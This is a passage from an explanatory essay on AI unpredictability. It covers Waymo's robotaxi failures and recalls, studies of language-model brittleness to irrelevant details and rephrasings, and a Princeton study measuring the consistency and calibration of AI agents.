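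Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not yet driven enough miles. Suppose that human drivers on these streets are in one fatal crash per 100 million miles (an invented figure). Over the distance Waymo has driven, they would be in about 2.7 fatal crashes, with about a 7% chance (e^−2.7) of being in none. So even a record of no fatal crashes would not show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, but a car could reduce serious injuries without reducing deaths by as much. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the kinds of fatal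 crash that human drivers already have.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), they got through 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go, and during the power cut many did so at once. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in traffic while they waited for answers. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that photographs showed some robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

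Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo told its cars to pull over and sent them back to their depots in waves. Waymo then updated the whole fleet to cross dark intersections more decisively and promised better emergency procedures.

This failure came from the design of the service, which could not handle so many requests at the same time. The cars had a rule for dark signals and mostly followed it, so it would be hard to blame the failure on a network meeting an unfamiliar object. Cautious human drivers would also have got stuck if they had all needed to phone the same office.

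### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the children are clear. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to do so, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin then reported 19 more cases, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district by letter that it was updating the software.

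According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the fault was that a car might slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo updated its software on November 17 and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which meant a software update because Waymo owns and updates all its cars. The update does not seem to have been enough. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating another case in Austin from January 12, 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

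School buses stop every school day, so Waymo cars driving past them is a poor example of failure in a rare situation. It better illustrates failure to follow a simple rule, which a learner driver can follow after hearing it once. Waymo has attributed the incidents to a "software issue", which could mean a fault in a neural network or in hand-written code. The failures barely show up in crash statistics, because passing a stopped school bus is counted only if it causes a crash.

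### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road during heavy rain. It slowed but kept going. The water swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty car had to be rescued from high water in the city on April 4. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had no complete software fix at first, so it kept its cars away from areas at risk of flash floods during intense rain and suspended its San Antonio service.

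Freeway construction zones remained a problem for longer. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 cases in which a car drove into a closed zone. In response, Waymo issued a recall in June and temporarily withdrew from freeways. The problem returned in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened its restrictions on November 6, but three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9. California then barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States while it worked on a fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn cases.

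In May, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled for a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the software did not retain the command while the officer was out of view. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove off without being told to go and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

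With the school buses, the flood and the police officer, the software detected enough to slow or stop the car, and failed only afterwards. Marcus thinks neural networks lack the sort of everyday understanding needed here, such as knowing that an officer behind a van still exists, or that water of unknown depth is a reason to stay out and not just to slow down. These cases support his view better than a misread photograph would. But Waymo could fix the officer problem by making the software remember a command, which requires far less than general intelligence.

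### Making the whole service more predictable than its networks

Waymo avoids some situations instead of relying on its networks to handle them. It operates a Level 4 system, which drives without human supervision but only under certain conditions. None of the cities in its safety data gets much snow, so the cars there don't have to drive in it. In the formula above, avoiding a situation brings its λᵢ close to zero, which works however badly the networks would handle it. The method requires someone to know which conditions are dangerous, and the company loses customers by using it. Waymo used it for the floods and the freeways because it could withdraw its cars much faster than it could train them to handle those conditions.

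Maps reduce the number of surprises further. Waymo maps roads before its cars drive on them, so the software can start from a stored layout of lanes and signals and look for changes. The stored map may also help explain why closed lanes are hard, since it would still show them as open.

The cars also carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If two sensors each missed one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one pedestrian in a million. Real misses are not independent, because heavy rain can degrade several sensors at once, but a second sensor still helps when a problem affects only the first.

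The last safeguard is that a car in an uncommon situation can send a request for help to a remote worker. Someone who thinks neural networks are unpredictable because they lack general intelligence can reasonably object that Waymo still relies on general intelligence, supplied by people. Waymo replies that the cars still drive themselves and the workers only provide information. Its crash figures cover the whole service, including the remote workers, so they don't show how well the cars would do without help.

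### A steady rate and a surprising next failure

Waymo's injury-crash rate has stayed about the same relative to that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison, made after 7.1 million miles, in which injury crashes were 80% less frequent than for human drivers. After 271 million miles, the figure is 82%. The baseline methods have changed, and the later total includes the earlier miles, but those are less than 3% of it. If the present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles continues, the next 100 million miles should bring about 67, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 51 and 83, which is predictable enough for an insurer to price.

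The same insurer could not have predicted that one of the crashes would involve a police officer hidden behind passing traffic. An invented example shows how the number of crashes can be predictable when their causes are not. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of rare trouble, each occurring once per billion miles. Over 271 million miles, a fleet would run into trouble about 271 times, give or take 30. Each incident could be any of the thousand kinds, and about 760 kinds would not have occurred at all. Even if the company perfectly fixed every kind after its first appearance, it would have removed less than a quarter of the danger. This is roughly what Marcus means when he calls the supply of edge cases endless, and it is compatible with a low and steady crash rate.

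Predicting a company's crash rate also requires mileage data, which outsiders may not have. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles but its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate how often the competitors' cars crash. Those cars may be as dependable as Waymo's, but outsiders cannot tell. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for comparing the companies' safety claims.

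### The same flaw in every car

Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, whereas if one human driver misunderstands a rule, others in the city usually don't make the same mistake that day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported that regulators estimated all 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall had the defect.

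Shared flaws leave the average alone but make bad days much worse. If each of N cars has a probability p of failing on a given day, and the correlation between any two cars' failures is ρ, the number of failures has mean Np and variance

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If each of 3,000 cars fails on one day in a thousand, the fleet averages three failures a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 1.7, and a day with twenty failures is practically impossible. If the correlation between any two cars' failures is 0.01, the average is still three, but the standard deviation rises to about 9.6. Most days then have fewer failures than before, and a few have far more.

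In the power cut, many cars needed help at once. If a thousand cars each need remote help 1% of the time, an average of ten need it at any moment. If their requests are independent, the chance that more than twenty need it at once is below 0.2%, so twenty workers seem enough. But if a blackout raises the figure to 10%, about a hundred cars need help at the same time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, argued that after the cars handled the blackout badly, regulators should demand some proof that they would handle an earthquake properly.

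Waymo's 271 million miles provide a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes, because each mile is another chance to crash. The record is less reassuring about events that affect a whole city at once, because only a few have happened so far. Waymo's average also combines many versions of its software, and a bad update could put a new flaw in thousands of cars before the average changed noticeably.

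Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction reaches every car. Waymo had sent the interim flood update to its whole fleet by the day the car went into the creek, and no city could retrain all its human drivers that quickly. But fast corrections don't always work. The school bus violations continued after an update that Waymo believed had fixed them.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a narrow system can have a low, predictable crash rate when people limit where it drives and help it when it gets stuck. The cars' failures give some support to the view that a better general understanding of the world would prevent many of the remaining surprises.

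## Word problems and puzzles with small changes

Go programs and driverless cars each do one kind of task, so we can't learn from their failures whether a broader system would be less brittle. Language models allow a more direct test because they answer questions on almost any subject. A researcher can take a question that a model answers correctly, change a detail that shouldn't matter and ask again. Several studies since 2024 have found large drops in accuracy after such changes, and some of the researchers think the drops show that the models don't genuinely reason.

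### Changing a question without changing the problem

In the question "Anna has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many does she have?", changing Anna's name to Maria leaves the answer at 7. Replacing the 3 with a 5 changes the answer but not the steps. Adding that two of the apples are green changes neither. If a model correctly answers a fraction *a* of the original questions and a fraction *b* of the changed ones, then *a* − *b* measures how brittle it is to that change. Because the same model answers both versions of each problem, its general ability and the difficulty of the subject largely cancel out.

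A drop can also have other causes. The model may have seen the originals and their answers in training, which raises a without raising b. The change may also make the question harder or ambiguous, which would lower b for a person too. Researchers need to rule out both before they attribute the drop to the model's reasoning.

### Oliver's kiwis

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that developers long used to compare language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 tests of 100 questions each. They ran the tests on 25 models set to always output the most probable next word, so random sampling did not affect the results.

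Across the 50 tests, the gap between a model's best and worst scores was over 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Gaps of this size are not surprising, though Mirzadeh and colleagues regard them as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on tests of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically be about 18 points apart. The spread shows only that the models got some versions of a problem right and others wrong.

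Most models also scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of new ones, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into their training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and for Llama3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested did worse on such problems, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65%. Even o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write out long reasoning before answering, became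 much less accurate.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them, so the models learned to turn every statement into an operation. For example, a mention of a discount tended to produce a multiplication whatever the context. Some models still did poorly when given eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question, although this helped others a great deal.

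### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

An overlapping group of researchers at Apple published a second test, which attracted even more attention. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and made the puzzles bigger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves and ten take at least 1,023.

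The team tested three models that could write out long working: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model was run 25 times at each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could produce up to about 64,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. Claude solved the puzzle with five disks nearly every time and began to fail at around eight. Near the point of collapse, the models also began writing less working, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

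*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure, in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without extended working. Its first 22 moves were correct. It then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3 and made more illegal moves. After move 63, its output stated that the puzzle was finished, although seven disks take at least 127 moves.

Critics objected that the solutions to the biggest puzzles were too long for the models to write out. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, which would take about 328,000 tokens, assuming ten tokens a move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models did very well on fifteen disks when the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves. The result was preliminary, and the program is a standard exercise for beginners, so a model could have memorised it. The objection also doesn't explain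 the failures at eight disks, where the list would take only about 2,550 tokens.

Both sides' results are consistent with models that knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 31 moves without error in 97% of attempts, 255 in 77%, 1,023 in 36% and 4,095 in under 2%. Its accuracy would appear to collapse even though its method had not changed. But a constant error rate doesn't easily explain why Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

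Another objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. In the larger versions the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. The revised paper limits its analysis to fewer than six pairs. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings, typically breaking a rule after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web than Tower of Hanoi solutions, and they admit that nobody can tell which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data.

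Developers have since replaced the leading models in both Apple studies, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. But newer models still do badly when a problem contains irrelevant information.

### Red herrings in a graduate economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models an exam of 60 graduate microeconomics problems. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all recent in mid-2026. Each problem has one correct answer, and none appears in a public source in the form used, so the models could not have memorised the exam.

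Each problem came in two versions. One contained a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the steps. The prompt sometimes also asked for a complete explanation, which makes four combinations, and every model answered each combination five times. Of the planned 60 × 4 × 38 × 5 = 45,600 answers, 45,402 received a score. Another language model graded most of them against the correct solutions, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. Akimitsu then estimated

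y = β₁d + β₂e + β₃de + model + problem + error

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, d is 1 if the problem contains a red herring, and e is 1 if the prompt asks for an explanation. The model and problem terms allow for the fact that some models are better and some problems harder.

The models got 58.7% of the clean problems right, and adding a red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points (95% interval roughly 8 to 18). Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points overall but didn't detectably reduce the drop, which was 13 points with an explanation and just under 12 without. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by 27 points in the worst case, and barely changed for the other, Claude Sonnet 4.

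Models that produce hidden reasoning by default lost 11.4 points, and models with no such mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Akimitsu ran every model in its default setting, so 16 models that can produce hidden reasoning, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, did not. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well those models resist red herrings with hidden reasoning turned on.

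The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the working in 85% of the responses to problems with a red herring and 86% of the responses to problems without one. A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the working would miss most of the errors, so n, the chance of noticing an error in time, is low.

Akimitsu separately asked each model to rate the problems' difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving them. The table groups the results by the model's rating of the clean version.

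| Model's own rating | Correct, clean | Correct, with red herring | Drop in points | Share of correct answers lost | Never solved when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% | 14% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% | 13% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% | 42% |

The red herring hurt performance most on problems that the model had rated as easy, which are the ones a person would be least likely to check. This is partly because a model can't do worse on a problem it never solves, and there were far more of those among the problems rated hardest. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model solved less than half the time, the trend was half as steep and no longer statistically significant. So it is fairly clear that the red herring hurts performance at least as much on problems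 rated easy as on those rated hard, but less clear that it hurts performance more.

The ratings also predicted success poorly in general. Their correlation with accuracy on the clean problems was only −0.19, and if anything, models rated the versions with a red herring as slightly easier.

### Near-identical instructions

People also vary how they phrase a request. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured how much this matters using 541 instructions that software can check, such as writing a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words. They produced nine variants of each instruction. Three rephrased it, three added a compatible extra requirement, and three changed a detail of the task, for example asking for around 450 words. To pass, a model had to succeed on the original and all nine variants.

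The next table gives the results for two strong and two weak models out of the 46 tested. The last column is the original accuracy raised to the tenth power, which would be the pass rate if every variant were exactly as hard as the original and failures occurred independently.

| Model | Original instruction | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions | All ten if failures were independent |
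|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

The best model's score drops from 95.9% to 78.4% when it has to pass all ten versions of an instruction. A stricter test like this lowers everyone's score, since even a student who gets 96% of questions right will get ten in a row right less than 96% of the time. The models passed all ten versions much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Their failures were concentrated on certain instructions, so success on one version is evidence of success on the others.

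Rephrasing alone lowered GPT-5's score by only 5.5 points, even though the model had to pass four times instead of once. Rephrasing is the purest test of brittleness because other changes, such as an extra requirement or a new word limit, can make the task slightly harder. In an earlier trial, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail to follow many instructions.

Dong and colleagues tried to predict which variants two small models would fail. They measured each method by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gets 0.5. The models' stated confidence got 0.55 and 0.52. A simple classifier that used the numbers inside the network just before it began to answer got 0.76 for both. So the networks contained some information about whether they would succeed, but their stated confidence barely reflected it.

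### How many of the errors were real?

Some apparent failures are caused by errors in the tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models questions from 15 popular tests and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. One problem put 20 cows in each of ten stalls and then divided some new cows among "the twenty stalls". Another specified 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but its official answer was 2. On most of the 15 tests, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. The true number of faults may be higher, since the method misses any faulty question on which every model gave the official answer.

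About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, the source of the kiwi problem, were faulty, and leading models by then scored about 95% on it, so the faulty questions could have accounted for all their remaining errors. But after Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the faulty questions, even the best models still made mistakes on most of the tests. In one question, someone stirs their coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models answered that the pen, not the coffee, got full of ink. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. People who know about that mistake can predict it, even though it is surprising the first time.

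When researchers compare two versions of a question, faults in the original mostly cancel out because both versions contain them, but faults introduced by the change don't. In the economics exam, the red herring would have had to spoil about 21% of the problems, or 13 of the 60, to produce the whole drop from 58.7%. That seems like a lot for problems that one economist designed with care, but outsiders can't easily check because Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data.

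### Are people any harder to distract?

Whether these results reveal a lack of general intelligence depends on how people would do on the same tests, since people are the usual example of general intelligence. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change, which is plausible, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. Akimitsu didn't give the economics exam to people, and Dong and colleagues didn't test people on their instructions either.

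People make similar mistakes. In a well-known classroom puzzle, a teacher tells children how many sheep and goats are on a ship and asks how old the captain is. Many children answer with the total number of animals. School problems rarely contain useless information, so pupils learn to use all of it. An adult might subtract the small kiwis, assuming they were mentioned for a reason. A graduate student in an exam has the same reason to think that a 37-word passage about the economy must matter.

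Shojaee and colleagues point to one comparison with people, from a mathematics contest for American high-school students. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, so the 2025 questions may have been easier, but language models scored lower on them. The 2024 questions had been public for longer, and the most likely explanation is that some had entered the models' training data. This difference between people and models concerns memory of old questions, not distraction.

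An economics department could easily run the missing experiment by giving half of its students the clean exam and the other half the version with red herrings. If the students also lost about 12 points, the exam would be a poor test of general intelligence. If they lost only two, the case that the models lack general intelligence would be much stronger.

### Do better models lose less?

If brittleness comes from a lack of general capability, it should shrink as models improve, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the instruction study, newer and larger models generally did better, and GPT-5 lost 18% of its original score on the ten-version test while Qwen3-0.6B lost 62%. However, arithmetic alone makes a model with a higher starting score lose less on such a test.

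In the economics exam, a model's accuracy on the clean problems did not correlate with the number of points it lost to red herrings. Among the strongest models, the loss ranged from 2 to 23 points, so overall ability would not help a buyer choose one that resists them. Whether stronger models are more robust depends on the measure. A 12-point loss removes about 15% of the correct answers from a model that started at 83%, and about 45% from one that started at 27%. But it also raises the stronger model's error rate from 17% to 29%, and someone who relies on that model will notice the extra errors more.

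Training can also reduce brittleness without making a model broadly more capable. Dong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on more variants of the same kind of instruction, and its score on the ten-version test rose steadily. Training it on general instructions lowered the score slightly. This supports the view that surprises come partly from how developers train models. Someone who blames a lack of general intelligence can reply that the extra training fixed only one weakness, as retraining on rings did for KataGo. To settle this, someone would have to train a model to ignore one kind of distraction and then test it on a very different kind.

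### From brittleness to a lack of reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and propose that language models instead imitate steps from their training data. The kiwi problem fits this idea well, because subtracting the small kiwis is a reasonable imitation of a school solution but makes no sense for counting fruit.

But a model that solves the problem without the red herring can evidently carry out the steps, so its mistake was in choosing which facts to use. Deciding what matters is arguably the core of general intelligence, since a person in an unfamiliar situation has to do it without a similar example to follow. People also do this well on some days and badly on others, and we wouldn't conclude from one careless exam that a student can't reason.

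Even with a misleading passage in the problem, models answered 46% of the economics questions correctly, and those were multi-step problems that had never been public in that form. This is also hard to explain if models only look up familiar solutions. They are better described as able to reason but easily misled. That weakness still matters in practice, because irrelevant details are much more common than rings on a Go board, and almost every real email or medical history contains some.

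These tests show that a broadly capable system can still be brittle, so breadth alone does not remove this kind of unpredictability. For the tests to support the stronger claim that models are brittle because they lack general intelligence, people would have to be much harder to distract with the same questions.

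## The same agent run five times on the same task

A researcher can also rerun a task without changing it. If the result changes, the wording can't be the cause.

Imagine two agents that both average 60% on a set of 100 tasks. The steady agent solves the same 60 tasks every time, while the erratic agent has an independent 0.6 probability of solving any task on each run. Running each task once doesn't distinguish them. If each agent runs every task five times, the steady agent succeeds in all five runs on 60% of the tasks, compared with about 8% (0.6⁵) for the erratic agent. The share of tasks solved at least once is still 60% for the steady agent but about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) for the erratic one.

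A company that uses the steady agent can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people. This doesn't work with the erratic agent, because it has the same 40% chance of failing every task. The best forecast is therefore always a 60% chance of success, which gives an average Brier penalty of 0.24. The erratic agent is more useful only when someone can test all five attempts and keep the best.

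### Flights, refunds and web searches

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how real agents compare with these two extremes. They tested 14 models for a preprint in February and 15 for the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, range from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April and May 2026.

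The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each has one short correct answer, and people typically answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. A simulated customer might want a one-way flight from New York to Seattle that leaves after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no insurance. The agent succeeds if the airline's database exactly matches the correct final state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

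The researchers planned to run every task five times under the same conditions, then repeat the tests with changes. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating hurried users who make typing errors. The harness made some tools fail, renamed data fields, and changed formats, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the researchers prompted the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded.

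### Four things to measure

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If a fraction p̂ of the runs succeed, the task's score is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent averages about 0.23 over five runs, because some of its tasks turn out the same way several times by luck. Related measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes in different runs, the order of those actions, and the time and money they use.

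Robustness is the agent's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9.

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group the confidence ratings into bands and calculate

1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of ratings in band b, N is the total number, ȳ_b is the actual success rate in the band and c̄_b is the average confidence. Discrimination is the measure that Dong and colleagues used, the chance that a success has a higher rating than a failure, so guessing again gives 0.5. The study's formula gives no credit for ties, although the standard version counts each one as half.

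An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it gives every task a 60% chance of success and succeeds on 60% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone choose which results to check. An agent that rates every success at 30% and every failure at 20% is poorly calibrated, but a manager could catch every failure by sending the lower-rated work to a person.

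### An error in the February formula

The preprint used a different formula for outcome consistency. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each task scored

1 − s² / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

where s² is the sample variance of the results. For K runs that either pass or fail, s² always equals K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂). The p̂ terms cancel, so with five runs every task with mixed results gets 1 − 5/4, or −0.25, which the software raised to zero. One success in five therefore counted the same as three in five, and an agent's score was just the share of its tasks with unanimous results.

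The earlier scores fit this exactly. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.538, or 14 of 26 tasks, and Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.423, or 11 of 26. Four readers independently reported the mistake, according to the study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and the final version uses (2p̂ − 1)² instead.

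The new formula distinguishes a four-to-one split from a three-to-two split, but it isn't independent of accuracy. An agent with accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The minimum is 0.81 at both 95% and 5% accuracy, even if failures occur completely at random, so very good and very bad agents both look consistent.

### How much the results varied

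GPT-5.2 is a real agent that can be compared with the two imaginary ones. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that it succeeded in 60.3% of its runs, with an outcome consistency of 0.795. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829 for the newer model. These percentages fit three runs on each of the 26 tasks, instead of the planned five, because 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs round to them and no whole number of successes in 130 runs rounds to either. If there were three runs per task, all three ended the same way on 20 tasks for GPT-5.2 and on 21 for GPT-5.5. The table shows what this implies, with ranges because two different splits of the successes fit the published scores.

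| Agent | Average success | Success in all three runs | Success in at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent (imaginary) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent (imaginary) | 60% | 22% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 46–50% | 69–73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 69–73% | 88–92% |

GPT-5.2 is much closer to the steady agent. An airline that had run these tasks before could predict most of the results. But three successes don't prove that a task is safe, since an agent with a 90% chance of success gets three in a row 73% of the time. More runs uncover more variation. In the earlier test with five runs, GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting got the same result all five times on only 14 of the 26 tasks. That is still far more than the four or so expected from an agent with the same average success rate and an equal chance on every task.

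GPT-5.5 varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton University's *Agent*, the dashboard's page on the model, gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench, and an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's open-ended questions allow more kinds of failure. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Their use of time and computing power varied more on the hardest GAIA questions.

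Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more. This may be true, but a small model can also be consistent by failing every time. In the GAIA results from Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the weakest agent answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any agent's. The lowest outcome consistency across both sets of tasks, 0.55, came from an agent with 50.3% accuracy, and the formula makes a low score easiest at around that accuracy.

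GPT-5.5's result on GAIA is better evidence that a capable model can be inconsistent, because accuracy doesn't explain the inconsistency. Its outcome consistency was 0.60, while an agent that answered 54.7% of the questions correctly scored 0.76. A fair comparison of large and small models would use tasks on which they have similar success rates.

### Why the same input can give different output

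A language model gives each possible next word i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring word approaches 1. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose that word. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever they could, which should have removed most of the random variation. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their default settings and may still have chosen some words randomly. The settings could therefore explain part of any difference in consistency between reasoning models and the others.

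Even at temperature zero, results can differ because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A company's server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from that word. If an agent searches with a different word, it may get different web pages, and after twenty steps two runs may have little in common.

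The agent's environment can also change between runs. GAIA requires live web searches, and web pages change. In τ-bench, software simulates the customer, and its messages can vary.

Engineers can remove the rounding differences by making the server add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually slows it down. This would make repeated runs identical without making the agent any better at its tasks. When two words are nearly tied, the agent would make the same choice each time, but a small change in the request might still change that choice. A test that only repeats the same request can't detect this brittleness.

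### Broken tools and rephrased requests

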